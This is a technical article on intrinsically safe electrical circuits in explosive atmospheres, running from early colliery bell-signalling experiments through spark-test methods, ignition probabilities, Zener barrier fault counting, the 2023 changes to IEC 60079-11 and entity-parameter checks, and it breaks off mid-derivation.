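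A relay, a small electromagnetic switch, could also help. The signal wires carry only the weak current that works the relay, which then closes a separate circuit for the bell. The engineer who proposed the six-volt limit ran a relay on 0.1 amperes and found that 0.6 amperes was needed to ignite coal gas, which ignites more easily than firedamp. He regarded relays as the complete solution, but Wheeler and Thornton were more cautious because relay coils have many turns and therefore high inductance. The most common relays were dangerous with more than four wet cells, and mines seldom used fewer than six.

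### The condenser and the file

Thomas Watts tested a remedy at a colliery company's coke works in South Wales, and it looked excellent until he changed the contacts. *Investigations into a System of Electric Bell Signalling for Use in Collieries* (Watts, 1914) describes his tests in a mixture of air and coke-oven gas. The gas was nearly half hydrogen and ignited more easily than methane, so Watts reasoned that anything safe in it would be safe in a mine.

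He first connected a condenser, now usually called a capacitor, across the contacts inside an ordinary bell. The bell had ignited the gas with four cells, but with the condenser it did not ignite it even with twelve. He then put a condenser across the signal wires themselves. Two cells had been enough to ignite the gas when one galvanised wire touched another. After he added the condenser, ten cells did not ignite it in repeated trials, although the spark was still vivid.

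Miners often signalled with a file, so Watts soldered a piece of one to the moving wire and dragged it against the fixed wire. The gas exploded as soon as he added the third cell. He raised the capacitance in steps from one microfarad to ten, and the gas still exploded with three or four cells. When he took the file off, ten cells again produced no ignition. Watts concluded that a condenser across the signal wires was useless for safety.

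He offered no explanation for the effect of the file. Perhaps the condenser absorbs the coil's energy when the wires part, then releases it in a spark if they touch again before the energy has drained away. Smooth wires may touch and part cleanly, but the teeth of a file make and break contact many times in one stroke.

A rapid series of sparks can also ignite gas when one spark does not. The Colliery Guardian (1916) reported tests of this in coal gas, at about 0.4 amperes, by the engineer who favoured relays. At 7 volts, breaking the circuit by hand never ignited the gas, even when he repeated it as fast as he could, but a trembler ignited it after one second. At 5 volts the trembler took ten seconds. He compared drawing a file across the wires to a trembler's action, and warned that the shape and material of the contacts could also determine whether a spark ignited gas.

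### From safe bells to certificates

A bell that passed a test could still become dangerous in use. In the same engineer's experiments, one bell ignited coal gas only at six volts or more, but after he tightened the trembler spring and narrowed the gap between the contacts, it ignited the gas at four. In August 1916 a letter to The Colliery Guardian (1916) pointed out another danger in Wheeler and Thornton's scheme. An electrician might install the right number of cells, but when they ran down and the bell grew faint, the man in charge might add more without telling him. The writer was promoting a rival system, which worked an enclosed switch with a pull wire, but the objection was sound because the cap held only while the battery stayed as specified.

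By November 1916 manufacturers were selling equipment to meet the new requirements. An advertisement in The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling with Bare Wires* (1916) offered relays with a special winding to overcome sparking on the line. Over the following decades, British testing authorities certified particular designs of bell and relay, which let them specify the battery along with the apparatus. The first British standard for intrinsically safe equipment, BS 1259, was issued in 1945.

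## How the ignition limits for gases are measured

Modern designers work from published curves, because a certificate for one design of bell doesn't help them design anything else. The curves give the voltage and current that a circuit can have before its sparks ignite a given gas. Laboratories get them by making thousands of sparks in explosive mixtures and counting the ignitions. Each point marks a current at which sparks seldom ignite the gas, and even weaker sparks occasionally ignite it.

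### Why a weak spark fails

A spark heats a small ball of gas, called a kernel. Fuel and oxygen react inside it and release heat, while the cold gas around it carries heat away. The heat released grows with the kernel's volume, and so as r³, where r is its radius. The heat lost grows with the surface area, r², times the temperature gradient at the edge, which is roughly proportional to 1/r, so the loss grows roughly as r. The ratio of heat released to heat lost therefore grows roughly as r². A kernel below a critical size cools and goes out, and a larger one spreads as a flame.

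The minimum ignition energy of a gas is the smallest spark energy found to ignite its most easily ignited mixture with air under test conditions. MARCOGAZ (2021), a European gas industry association, gives 0.28 millijoules for methane and 0.017 for hydrogen. Gas at about 1,900°C, roughly the temperature of a flame, contains about 0.4 millijoules of added heat per cubic millimetre. Methane's minimum would therefore heat a ball of gas about 1.1 millimetres across to that temperature, and hydrogen's a ball about 0.4 millimetres across. Hydrogen burns much faster, so a smaller ball of burning gas can replace the heat it loses.

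Su, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical prediction model for minimum ignition energy of combustible gas mixtures*, turned this heat balance into a numerical model. They treated the spark as a hot cylinder and used how the temperature changed over time to judge whether a flame would take hold.

All these figures are for ordinary air. In a table from Dow, butane needs 0.25 millijoules to ignite in air and 0.009 in pure oxygen, so a circuit that is safe in air could be dangerous near an oxygen leak.

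### Gas groups

Standards sort gases into groups so that one certificate can cover many gases. Group I is methane in mines. Groups IIA, IIB and IIC are for gases in other industries, in order of increasing ease of ignition. Propane represents IIA, ethylene IIB and hydrogen IIC. Outside mines, methane belongs to IIA.

The sorting relies on two measurements that rank gases in the same order as ignition energy does. One is the safe gap, the widest gap between two metal faces that stops an explosion on one side from igniting gas on the other. The other is the current ratio, the smallest current that ignites the gas when contacts break a circuit containing a standard coil, divided by the same current for methane. Group IIA gases have a safe gap of at least 0.9 millimetres or a current ratio above 0.8. Group IIC gases have a gap of 0.5 millimetres or less or a ratio below 0.45, and IIB lies between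 them.

The safe gaps below come from *A New Ignition Source for the Determination of Safety Characteristics of Gases* (Spitzer, Riesner and colleagues, 2023). The minimum ignition energy for ethylene comes from *MIE Minimum Ignition Energy*, a list from the supplier Heating and Process, and 0.25 millijoules is the usual figure for propane. The last two columns describe the coil test that technicians use to check the spark-test apparatus.

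| Gas | Group | Minimum ignition energy (mJ) | Safe gap (mm) | Test current in a 95 mH coil (mA) | Energy stored in that coil (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | I | 0.28 | 1.14 | 110 | 0.57 |
| Propane | IIA | 0.25 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.48 |
| Ethylene | IIB | 0.07 | 0.65 | 65 | 0.20 |
| Hydrogen | IIC | 0.017 | 0.29 | 30 | 0.043 |

The coil holds two to three times the minimum ignition energy in every row. Some of the surplus heats the metal contacts instead of the gas.

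### The spark-test apparatus

The spark-test apparatus repeatedly makes and breaks a circuit inside a chamber of explosive gas, much as Wheeler's motor-driven contacts did in 1914. The 2006 edition of the international standard IEC 60079-11 describes the apparatus in detail, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive atmospheres, Part 11* (2008) reprints the text.

Four tungsten wires, each 0.2 millimetres thick, hang from a rotating holder above a cadmium disc with two slots. The wires are 11 millimetres long and the holder sits 10 millimetres above the disc, so the wires bend and press against the disc. The holder turns 80 times a minute, and the disc turns more slowly in the opposite direction. As a wire slides onto the disc it closes the circuit, and as it slips off the edge or into a slot it opens the circuit and makes a spark.

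A test runs as follows.

1. The technician fills the chamber with the most easily ignited mixture of the test gas: 8.3% methane, 5.25% propane, 7.8% ethylene or 21% hydrogen in air.
2. A calibration run at 24 volts, with the 95-millihenry coil and the current in the table above, must ignite the gas within 440 revolutions. If it doesn't, the technician checks the circuit and the mixture, cleans or replaces the wires, and may have to replace the disc.
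3. The technician connects the apparatus at a place where the circuit under test could break or short. MSHA's *Spark Ignition Test* (2016), from the US mine safety regulator, calls this the "point of test".
4. For direct current, the apparatus runs for 400 revolutions, or five minutes, with 200 in each polarity. Alternating current requires 1,000 revolutions.
5. The technician repeats the calibration. If it fails, the whole test is void.

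With four wires, 400 revolutions make at least 1,600 sparks.

Above 3 amperes the machine's wires become hot enough to ignite the gas themselves, and bent or frayed wires make the machine more sensitive. The current edition of the standard dates from 2023. BSI, the British standards body, will withdraw its 2012 version at the end of 2027 (*Explosive atmospheres*, 2024).

### Three kinds of curve

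Most designers never run the test. The standard lets them compare a simple circuit with reference curves, which come from many runs on the apparatus. To find one point, a laboratory holds the gas and voltage constant and varies the current until it finds the level at which ignition begins.

A resistive circuit stores almost no energy, so its curve plots current against supply voltage. At 35 volts, the standard's limits are 455 milliamperes for Group I, 368 for IIA, 266 for IIB and 111 for IIC. The curve for inductive circuits plots current against inductance, and the curve for capacitive circuits plots voltage against capacitance.

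The stored energy that the standard permits varies with voltage, so a single energy limit could not replace the capacitor curve. For Group IIC, the limit is 8.4 microfarads at 12 volts, which stores 0.6 millijoules, and 0.4 microfarads at 25 volts, which stores 0.125 millijoules. Both energies are far above hydrogen's minimum ignition energy of 0.017 millijoules, because a low-voltage spark between metal contacts transfers its energy to the gas inefficiently.

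### What the curves mark

James Cawley, an engineer at the US Bureau of Mines, compared the published curves with actual ignitions in *A Statistical Determination of Spark Ignition Safety Factors* (1986). He used a method that the Bureau had applied to explosives. In each trial, he ran the apparatus for 400 revolutions at a chosen current. If the gas ignited, he lowered the current slightly for the next trial, and if it did not, he raised it slightly. The trials therefore gathered around the current that ignites the gas half the time. He ran 100 trials for each point.

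The table gives the mean igniting currents for resistive circuits, in milliamperes.

| Supply voltage | Methane | Propane | Ethylene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 V | 3,130 | 2,633 | 1,182 |
| 30 V | 792 | 551 | 341 |
| 40 V | 410 | 277 | 208 |
| 50 V | 274 | 182 | 153 |

The published US curves lay close to these means. For methane, the mean was 30% above the curve at 20 volts but only 7 to 11% above it from 30 to 50 volts. At 50 volts, one ignition occurred about 25 milliamperes below the curve. For propane, ignitions occurred below the curve from about 25 to 50 volts. The inductive curves were also close to the means. The ethylene curve at 1 millihenry was about 8% above the mean, so a circuit on that curve would probably fail a standard test. The capacitor curve for methane was more conservative and lay near the lowest values at which Cawley saw ignition.

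Cawley's measurements also bear on the old argument about stored energy. As the inductance rose from 0.5 to 600 millihenries, the mean current needed to ignite methane fell from 1,314 to 42 milliamperes, but the stored energy stayed between 0.4 and 0.7 millijoules. Wheeler and Thornton's altered bell had needed between 8 and 91 millijoules. Cawley's coils had no iron core to absorb energy, and thin tungsten wires take little heat from a spark, so the modern apparatus is a much harsher test. Cawley remarks that standards bodies adopted more sensitive machines as they became available, without working out how much margin each one added over real conditions.

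According to the international standard, a circuit that passes on the curves may still ignite the gas in the apparatus. For aviation fuels, Bane and Shepherd (2009) report in *Statistical Analysis of Electrostatic Spark Ignition* that treating ignition as probabilistic seems to fit the scatter in test results better than assuming a fixed minimum energy.

### How much the 1.5 factor buys

The usual safeguard against this scatter is a safety factor of 1.5, which the standard requires only for some protection levels and faults. For resistive and inductive circuits, the laboratory raises the current to 1.5 times the maximum the circuit could deliver under the specified fault. For capacitive circuits, it raises the voltage by the same factor. A designer using the curves instead divides the limit read from the curve by 1.5, which at 30 volts lowers the Group I limit from 710 milliamperes to 473.

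When Cawley wrote, the US mine regulator applied the safety factor of 1.5 to energy. For a coil, this raised the current by only 22%, whereas applying the factor to current raises the energy by 125%. The factor did not come from ignition data. Cawley defends it by arguing that it had proved adequate over 30 years of use.

In *Probability of Spark Ignition in Intrinsically Safe Circuits*, Cawley (1988) tested the factor's effect with up to five million sparks at a single setting. The table gives some of his results for a 30-volt resistive circuit in methane. The last column is calculated from these results for a standard test of 1,600 sparks.

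| Current (mA) | Chance of ignition per spark | Chance that a standard test ignites the gas |
|---|---|---|
| 735 | 1 in 8,300 | 17% |
| 500 | 1 in 67,000 | 2.4% |
| 450 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.6% |
| 400 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.1% |
| 350 | None in 5 million sparks | – |

At the factored limit of 473 milliamperes, the chance of ignition is about 1 in 80,000 per spark, roughly a tenth of the chance near the unfactored limit. That reduction is useful but modest for a method whose name implies that ignition cannot happen. The same reduction in current lowers the chance more for coils. In an earlier study, which Cawley cites, M. Matasovic estimated that lowering the chance in methane from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million requires dividing the current by about 1.5 for coils and 2.9 for resistive circuits. The results for the lowest probabilities were extrapolated.

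The five-minute test is too short to detect chances this small. If a circuit makes 1,600 sparks without an ignition, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of ignition per spark is below about 1 in 500. The protection comes from testing at 1.5 times the current and from the steep fall in the chance of ignition as the current is reduced.

Estimates of the ignition probability at the limit curves also differ. *Inherently safe despite higher pressure*, from PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, puts it at 1 in 1,000. Cawley's sparks near the curve ignited methane about an eighth as often. The Bureau of Mines' *Influence of Environmental Factors on Spark Ignition Probability* reports significant variation even when researchers closely control the gas and circuit, so such differences are not surprising.

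Cawley also suggested that ignition stops below some current, which would make the safety factor infinite. His 30-volt results are weak evidence for this. Extending his trend to 350 milliamperes gives about 0.85 expected ignitions in five million sparks, so a run with none would happen by luck more than 40% of the time. The coil results are stronger evidence. At 90 milliamperes in a 100-millihenry coil, the trend predicted about 20 ignitions and none occurred. The chance of ignition evidently falls faster than the trend there, and the heat balance in a small kernel gives a reason to expect that, but no finite number of sparks could show that the chance reaches zero.

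### A spark in service

Cawley's probabilities apply to a spark in the most easily ignited gas mixture. A spark in a working mine usually occurs in air with little or no methane, so the chance of an explosion is much lower.

Suppose a loose connection in a 30-volt, 473-milliampere circuit sparks 1,000 times a year, flammable gas surrounds it 1% of the time, and the mixture is close to 8.3% methane for a tenth of that time. On average, one spark a year then occurs in the most easily ignited mixture. The chance of an explosion is about 1 in 80,000 a year, if sparks in the other mixtures are too weak to matter. *Ignition Energy and Ignition Probability of Methane-Hydrogen-Air Mixtures* supports the assumption that the mixture matters this much. Its experiments yielded a rule that predicts the lowest energy needed to ignite any given mixture from the composition of the most easily ignited mixture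 and the energy needed to ignite it.

This calculation treats the sparks and the gas as independent, but in a mine they may not be, because a roof fall can release gas and break a wire at the same moment. If all 1,000 sparks met the worst mixture, the chance of ignition would rise to about 1 in 80. The cap on the circuit would be the same, but the low odds of a spark meeting that mixture would no longer provide most of the protection.

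Real contacts also differ from the test, which uses tungsten and cadmium. In *Influence of Electrode Material on Spark Ignition Probability*, the Bureau of Mines (1992) investigated sparks between materials more likely to touch in a mine, such as copper, brass, aluminium and steel.

### Hot surfaces

A circuit whose sparks are too weak to ignite gas can still ignite it by overheating a component. A spark releases its energy once, in a tiny volume, but a hot resistor keeps heating the gas around it for as long as current flows. A 30-volt supply that can drive 473 milliamperes into a short circuit can also deliver about 3.5 watts to a component of matching resistance, enough to make a small resistor very hot.

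The gases that are easiest to ignite with a spark are not always the easiest to ignite with a hot surface. MARCOGAZ lists ignition temperatures of 537°C for methane and 560°C for hydrogen, so hydrogen is slightly harder to ignite with a hot surface, although it needs about a sixteenth of the spark energy. Ether vapour ignites at about 170°C, yet its minimum spark energy of 0.19 millijoules is not far below methane's.

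Equipment carries a temperature class as well as a gas group. The classes cap the surface temperature at 450°C for T1, 300°C for T2, 200°C for T3, 135°C for T4, 100°C for T5 and 85°C for T6. A T1 device would be acceptable in hydrogen if its circuit met the IIC limits, but ether requires T4.

### Research on contact sparks

Engineers would prefer to calculate the limits because test results vary so much. Shekhar, Gortschakow and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical investigation of transient, low-power metal vapour discharges*, call the existing experimental methods unreliable and set out to model the spark. They drew a tungsten wire off the edge of a cadmium block at up to 30 volts and filmed the discharge every 10 microseconds. The discharge grew to about 0.3 millimetres and lasted between 30 microseconds and 5 milliseconds.

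They found that the discharge needs at least 10 volts to exist, and their model assumes that the energy from those 10 volts heats the cadmium instead of the gas. Only the voltage above 10 helps to ignite anything. This goes some way to explaining why the igniting current climbs so steeply at low voltages in Cawley's 1986 results. With a resistive supply of voltage V and short-circuit current I, the most power that can reach the gas is

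P = I(V − 10)²/4V

For methane, the mean igniting currents give 3.9 watts at 20 volts, 2.6 at 30, 2.3 at 40 and 2.2 at 50. The current varies elevenfold over that range, but the power varies less than twofold. The comparison is rough because the team fitted its model to currents of 70 to 250 milliamperes, while Cawley's currents reached 3 amperes.

The model predicted the voltage and current of new discharges well, including with resistive and inductive supplies, but predicting ignition is harder. The team tried to simplify the physics by assuming that all the particles at any point in the discharge share one temperature. The resulting electrical resistance differed widely from the measurements, so a reliable calculation will probably need a more complicated model. The apparatus is still part of the 2023 standard, and the Bureau of Indian Standards lists a new definition of it among that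 standard's changes.

### Hydrogen in natural gas

Gas companies are considering adding hydrogen to natural gas, so they need to know how much hydrogen would move the mixture out of Group IIA. The British oil industry's code treated mixtures with up to 30% hydrogen as ordinary fuels. Lindstedt, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *Predictions of Minimum Spark Ignition Energy and Quenching Distances*, simulated flames growing from small kernels and judged this limit conservative. In their simulations, mixtures of methane and hydrogen approached ethylene's ignition energy only at about 60% hydrogen, and mixtures of propane and hydrogen at about 70%.

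In *Experimental determination of minimum ignition current (MIC) ratio of hydrogen/methane (H2NG) blends*, Janes, Lesage and colleagues (2017) used contact sparks to measure igniting currents for blends of up to 20% hydrogen. Their results could put blends with more than 14% hydrogen in Group IIB. Other measurements and the existing standards keep those blends in IIA, and a committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission took up the contradiction.

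Part of the disagreement may come from where the boundary lies. If the current ratio falls linearly from 1 for methane to 0.8 at 14% hydrogen, a 5% error in the measured current moves the boundary by about three percentage points of hydrogen. An error of that size is easy to make with such a variable test.

The 1.5 safety factor would absorb most of the effect of a wrong classification. At 35 volts, a IIA circuit with the factor applied may carry 245 milliamperes, and the IIB limit without the factor is 266. If a blend classed as IIA proved as easy to ignite as ethylene, the circuit would still be just below the IIB curve, with almost none of its margin left.

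## Protection levels ia, ib and ic and the faults they count

Ignition curves show how much voltage and current a circuit may safely have, but not how much it could have after something breaks. IEC 60079-11 therefore prescribes the faults that the designer must assume. A circuit at protection level ia must be unable to ignite the gas even with two faults in its safety components. Level ib requires this with one fault and level ic with none. Other faults are not counted, and the designer must assume any number of them.

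### Inside a Zener barrier

Suppose two wires connect a pressure sensor in a hydrogen compressor house to a control room. The sensor needs only 24 volts, but the control-room equipment runs on the mains, and a fault there could put 250 volts on the wires. To prevent this, an engineer connects the equipment to the wires through a Zener barrier, a small sealed unit in the control room, rated here at 28 volts and 300 ohms. In order from the control-room side, the barrier contains a fuse, a set of diodes that connect the wire to earth, and a resistor in series with the wire to the sensor.

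A Zener diode passes almost no current until the voltage across it reaches a set value, then conducts heavily and holds the voltage there. In normal use the wire is at 24 volts and the diodes are idle. If 250 volts reaches the wire, the diodes conduct to earth and keep the wire at 28 volts.

The diodes would soon burn out if the fuse did not cut off the supply. The standard assumes that a fuse may carry 1.7 times its rated current indefinitely, so a 50-milliampere fuse could pass 85 milliamperes without opening, and a diode at 28 volts would then have to dissipate 2.4 watts. In a serious fault, the current is much larger until the fuse opens. Mains at 250 volts peaks at 354 volts, and if the cold fuse has a resistance of 20 ohms, the surge could reach about 18 amperes. If the diode's published data do not show that it can withstand the surge, the manufacturer tests it with at least five pulses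 of that size and checks that its voltage has shifted by no more than 5%. The fuse protects only the diodes, because it opens too slowly to stop a spark from igniting the gas.

The resistor limits the current. If the two wires touch in the compressor house, at most 28/300 amperes, or 93 milliamperes, can flow. The barrier can deliver at most 0.65 watts to anything beyond it. The 28 volts and 300 ohms must both be worst-case values. The diodes must hold the wire to 28 volts even at the top of their manufacturing tolerance, and a resistor with a 5% tolerance needs a nominal value of about 316 ohms to stay at or above 300.

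### Which faults count

The standard's basic test for a safety component is how close it runs to its ratings. At levels ia and ib, it may run at no more than two-thirds of its manufacturer's maximum voltage, current and power, even under the faults the designer must assume. If it meets this limit and the other construction rules, its failure is a countable fault, and the protection level sets how many countable faults the circuit must survive. Otherwise, its failure is a non-countable fault, and the designer must assume that it and every other such component have failed in whatever combination is most dangerous.

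The barrier's resistor dissipates 2.6 watts when the output is shorted, so it needs a rating of at least 3.9 watts. A 3-watt resistor would be within its manufacturer's limit, but the designer would have to assume that it could fail to any value, including zero, in addition to the countable faults, so the barrier could not reach ia or ib.

Some components cannot qualify at these levels however lightly they are loaded. The failure of a microprocessor is always non-countable, so designers cannot rely on software to limit energy. They must assume that a chip can fail with any combination of its pins shorted or disconnected. The text of the 2023 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints in full, rules out failure-rate analysis for chips and specifically states that analysis under IEC 61508, a general standard for the reliability of electronic safety systems, is not enough. At level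 ic, which is more lenient, a program may set the threshold at which a hardware limiter acts but may not operate the limiter itself.

When one fault causes others, such as a short circuit that burns out the next component, they count together as one. A fault also does not change type within a scenario, so a diode that has failed open does not later become a short circuit.

### Two faults, one or none

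Each level combines a number of countable faults with a safety factor, which for a resistive circuit like this one applies to the current.

| Level | Countable faults assumed | Non-countable faults assumed | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ia | None or one | Any number | 1.5 |
| ia | Two | Any number | 1.0 |
| ib | None or one | Any number | 1.5 |
| ic | None | Any number | 1.0 |

The designer also has to assume the highest voltage that can reach the barrier from the control room, the worst temperature, and an output that is shorted, open or earthed.

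In the barrier, the dangerous countable fault is a diode that fails open. A diode that fails short only lowers the voltage. If no diode worked, the peak of the mains could drive about 1.2 amperes through the resistor at 354 volts. The hydrogen table ends at 45 volts, where the limit is only 68 milliamperes. The highest protection level a barrier can reach therefore depends on how many separate diode paths it has, each of which may be a single diode or several in series.

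| Diode chains | After one countable fault | After two countable faults | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No voltage limit | No voltage limit | ic |
| Two | 28 V and 93 mA | No voltage limit | ib |
| Three | 28 V and 93 mA | 28 V and 93 mA | ia |

The chains never match exactly. If they limit the wire to 26, 27 and 28 volts, the worst pair of faults disables the 26-volt and 27-volt chains, so the designer has to use 28 volts.

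A barrier can also reach ia with only two chains if its diodes pass extra tests. The manufacturer keeps each diode at 150°C for two hours, sends the surge pulses through it, and compares its voltage before and after. The assessor then assumes that only one chain can fail, presumably because defective diodes tend to fail early and the heat makes them fail in the factory. Two identical circuits can therefore have different levels because one manufacturer tested its diodes more thoroughly, even though the same number of chains must fail in each before hydrogen could ignite.

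### How the 93 milliamperes compares

At 28 volts, the standard permits 180 milliamperes in hydrogen, based on spark-test curves, or 120 after dividing by the safety factor of 1.5. The barrier's 93 milliamperes is 22% below the 120 limit and about half the 180 limit. With the safety factor included, the limits at 28 volts are 299 milliamperes in the ethylene group and 515 in a mine.

The margin is smaller when measured in volts, because a higher voltage both raises the current through the resistor and lowers the permitted current. At 30 volts the barrier would deliver 100 milliamperes against a limit of 101, and slightly above 30 volts it would exceed the limit. For the same reason, the margin widens at lower voltages. In the standard's worked example, a 23.5-volt battery behind a 300-ohm resistor supplies 78 milliamperes, and the limit before the safety factor is 275.

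Dropping the factor to 1.0 for the second fault allows a higher chance of ignition in a rarer situation. In Cawley's methane tests at 30 volts, the 1.5 factor cut the chance of ignition per spark roughly tenfold. This barrier keeps its full margin after two faults because the surviving chain still limits the voltage to 28 volts and the resistor is unchanged.

### Why one resistor is enough

The barrier has three diode chains but only one resistor. If the resistor could fail to a low value, a single fault would remove the current limit and rule out both ia and ib. The standard accepts that certain resistors can fail only by going open, which stops the current. These must be a film type, a wire-wound type that will not unwind if the wire breaks, or a printed type under a protective coating.

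There is a good physical reason for this. A film resistor is a thin conducting layer on an insulating body, and overheating or cracking it removes conducting material, so its resistance should rise. Metal is unlikely to bridge the whole length of the film from inside the resistor, but something outside, such as a splash of solder, might connect the ends, so the standard has separate rules for the spacing of the external connections. The manufacturer must also seal the barrier or fit an enclosure that nobody can open and restore, which prevents a technician from replacing the resistor with the wrong one.

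A transistor can also limit current, and it drops less voltage in normal use than a resistor. But it can fail as a short circuit, so a design that uses transistors needs redundant ones. The standard classifies particular constructions as "infallible" only against particular failures. The most important claim about the barrier, that no more than 93 milliamperes can flow, depends on one of these judgements.

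### Levels, zones and mines

Engineers divide a plant into zones by how often explosive gas is present. In zone 0, the gas is present continuously, for long periods or frequently, as in the space above the liquid in a petrol tank. In zone 1, it is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation. In zone 2, it is unlikely to occur in normal operation and would last only a short time if it did. A common rule of thumb is that gas is present for more than 1,000 hours a year in zone 0 and less than 10 hours a year in zone 2.

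As a rule, ia equipment can go in any zone, ib in zones 1 and 2, and ic only in zone 2. IEC 60079-11 matches the three levels to equipment categories called Ga, Gb and Gc, and installation rules match those categories to zones. Matching equipment to zones takes into account how likely gas is to be present, which the fault count leaves out. In zone 2 a spark would rarely meet gas, so a circuit that one fault could make dangerous may be acceptable. In zone 0 almost every spark would meet gas, so nearly all the protection has to come from limiting the circuit's energy.

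The barrier stays in the control room, where there is no explosive gas. Its protection level applies to the wires that run from it into the hazardous area. If the compressor house is zone 1, a two-chain ib barrier would be enough. An ia barrier would give extra protection or let the company reclassify the area later.

Mining equipment has its own categories, Ma for level ia and Mb for level ib, with none for ic. Mb equipment must be switched off when explosive gas appears, but Ma equipment may keep running, which matters for gas detectors and telephones because miners need them most at that moment.

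In the United States, the mine regulator MSHA decides which equipment may enter gassy mines. A rule it issued in December 2024 lets manufacturers seek approval under consensus standards in the IEC 60079 family. Federal rules adopt a particular edition of such a standard, so later IEC changes do not automatically apply in American mines.

### What the fault count leaves out

With an ia barrier, any wiring mistake, software error or equipment failure in the control room is harmless if it puts no more than the rated maximum voltage on the barrier. Safety is not guaranteed outside the assumptions behind the barrier's rating, such as when a higher voltage reaches it.

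The first assumption is the number of faults. Three diodes could fail open, and two of those failures could go unnoticed for years because the diodes do nothing in normal service. Manufacturers check every component of every finished barrier, but those checks can't detect failures that happen after it leaves the factory.

Counting two faults also gives much less protection if the failures share a cause. Suppose each of the three chains has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed open. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three have failed is one in a billion. If there is a one in a million chance that a bad batch of diodes or a large surge makes all three fail together, that is a thousand times more likely. The rule that treats a fault and its consequences as one fault doesn't cover such shared causes, because it applies only to damage that spreads from one component to another.

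The count also leaves out parts that the standard treats as infallible. Besides the resistor, the barrier relies on a single fuse opening when it should and on the copper tracks that join the diodes to earth. The standard sets construction rules for each. For example, a track is acceptable if it consists of two parallel strips that are thick enough and at least a millimetre wide. A manufacturing error that breaks these rules could disable the barrier without any countable fault.

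The barrier also has a maximum supply voltage, usually 250 volts. If a 400-volt cable in the same cabinet touches the wrong terminal, the surge exceeds what the fuse and diodes were tested for. Even below the maximum voltage, the mains must not be able to deliver more current than the fuse can interrupt, normally 1,500 amperes. The assessment also excludes brief spikes above the maximum voltage.

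Correct installation matters most for this type of barrier because its diodes must divert current to earth. If the earth wire has come loose, they cannot limit the voltage. The standard therefore requires a substantial connection, such as two separate copper wires of at least 1.5 square millimetres each or one of at least four. Even with an intact earth wire, a fault in another machine that sends 20 amperes through one ohm of shared earth wiring raises the barrier's earth 20 volts above the metalwork in the compressor house. A sensor wire that touches that metalwork could then spark at 48 volts and 160 milliamperes, far above the hydrogen limit. The barrier gives no protection if a mains cable touches the sensor wire on the hydrogen side.

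One loose earth connection can disable many barriers at once, because a control cabinet may hold fifty barriers on a single metal bar. The assessor considers two faults in each barrier separately, so every certificate would remain correct even if none of the fifty could limit the voltage. Preventing this depends on procedural safeguards, namely the installer's work and regular inspection.

### What the 2023 edition changed

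The seventh edition of IEC 60079-11, published in January 2023, replaced the 2011 edition. India stopped using the old edition after 1 April 2025 (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Guidelines for implementation of Revised IS/IEC 60079 (Part 11)*, 2025), well ahead of Britain. According to the foreword, the changes should not normally affect equipment already on the market.

The new edition now permits transistor current limiters at level ia, provided that the designer checks both the steady output and the brief surge before the limiter reacts. But in a diode barrier, only a fuse or resistor may protect the diodes. Where an ia barrier uses two chains, the assessor now counts the failure of a whole path, including the track that connects it to earth, as one fault. Previously that track had to be infallible.

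Other changes close gaps in the rules. Connectors and tracks now need suitable ratings for their failure to be countable, and only the three accepted types of resistor still qualify. The edition also adds rules for supercapacitors, which designers must treat as batteries of limited capacity that cannot limit their own voltage.

The IEC has since issued interpretation sheets, and BSI prints the first three with the British version. Sheet 1 confirms that designers can ignore the temperature inside a sealed chip, because gas cannot reach it. Sheet 2 concerns resettable fuses, whose resistance rises when excess current heats them. They can limit overheating but not sparks. Sheet 3 classes digital potentiometers, which are resistors that load their setting from memory at start-up, as programmable components, so designers may not rely on them at ia or ib. The copy sold by the IEC (2023) also includes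 sheets 4 and 5, from September 2025, and a corrigendum of June 2023. A second corrigendum followed in May 2026, and BSI added it to the British text that July.

Two of the 2023 changes followed ignitions in places the old rules had not required anyone to check. Some single lithium cells can ignite gas when short-circuited, even though they supply less than 4.5 volts. Shekhar and colleagues' model of contact sparks, in which a discharge needs at least 10 volts, would not predict this. The cells probably ignite gas because they deliver very large currents, which could melt and scatter hot metal. Designers must now assess the spark risk from such cells.

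The other change removes catalytic gas sensors from the standard's scope for hydrogen. These sensors detect gas by burning a little of it on a catalyst, and tests showed that they can ignite hydrogen with no electrical input. Connecting one to the compressor house's 28-volt barrier would not prevent this, because the energy comes from the gas.

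## Proving a connected circuit safe from its parts' certificates

Connecting two certified devices does not necessarily make a safe circuit. The barrier in the control room, the transmitter in the compressor house and the cable between them usually come from different manufacturers, and an electrician first connects them on site. Nobody spark-tests the finished circuit. A hundred barrier models and five hundred transmitter models make 50,000 possible pairs, each of which could have any length of cable.

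Certifiers avoid this problem by examining each device separately and printing a few limits, called entity parameters, on its certificate. An engineer can then check any combination of devices by comparing their limits.

### Five checks

The barrier's certificate lists output parameters, marked with an "o", and the transmitter's lists input parameters, marked with an "i". The cable adds capacitance (Cc) and inductance (Lc).

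| Quantity | Barrier | Transmitter | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Uo, the most it can deliver | Ui, the most it can safely receive | Uo ≤ Ui |
| Current | Io, the most it can deliver | Ii, the most it can safely receive | Io ≤ Ii |
| Power | Po, the most it can deliver | Pi, the most it can safely receive | Po ≤ Pi |
| Capacitance | Co, the most that may be connected to it | Ci, the most it adds to the circuit | Ci + Cc ≤ Co |
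| Inductance | Lo, the most that may be connected to it | Li, the most it adds to the circuit | Li + Lc ≤ Lo |

The barrier's voltage, current and power limits already allow for the faults that its protection level counts.

The first three checks keep the transmitter within the conditions of its approval. Control Design's *How intrinsic safety aims to protect low energy systems* explains that the certifier evaluates the device using Ui, Ii and Pi as the maximum values at its terminals. If the barrier could supply more power than Pi, a component in the transmitter might become hotter than the device's temperature class allows.

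The last two checks limit the energy stored outside the barrier. A cable is a pair of long conductors separated by insulation, so it stores energy as a capacitor does, and it also has some inductance. If the cable shorts or breaks, that stored energy can go into the spark along with the energy the barrier supplies.

### How long the cable can be

The barrier from the previous section holds its output to 28 volts behind a 300-ohm resistor, so its Uo is 28 volts and its Io is 93 milliamperes. To see why its Po is V²/4R, or 0.65 watts, suppose that the barrier (voltage V, resistance R) feeds a load of resistance r. The current is V/(R + r) and the load receives

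P = V²r/(R + r)²

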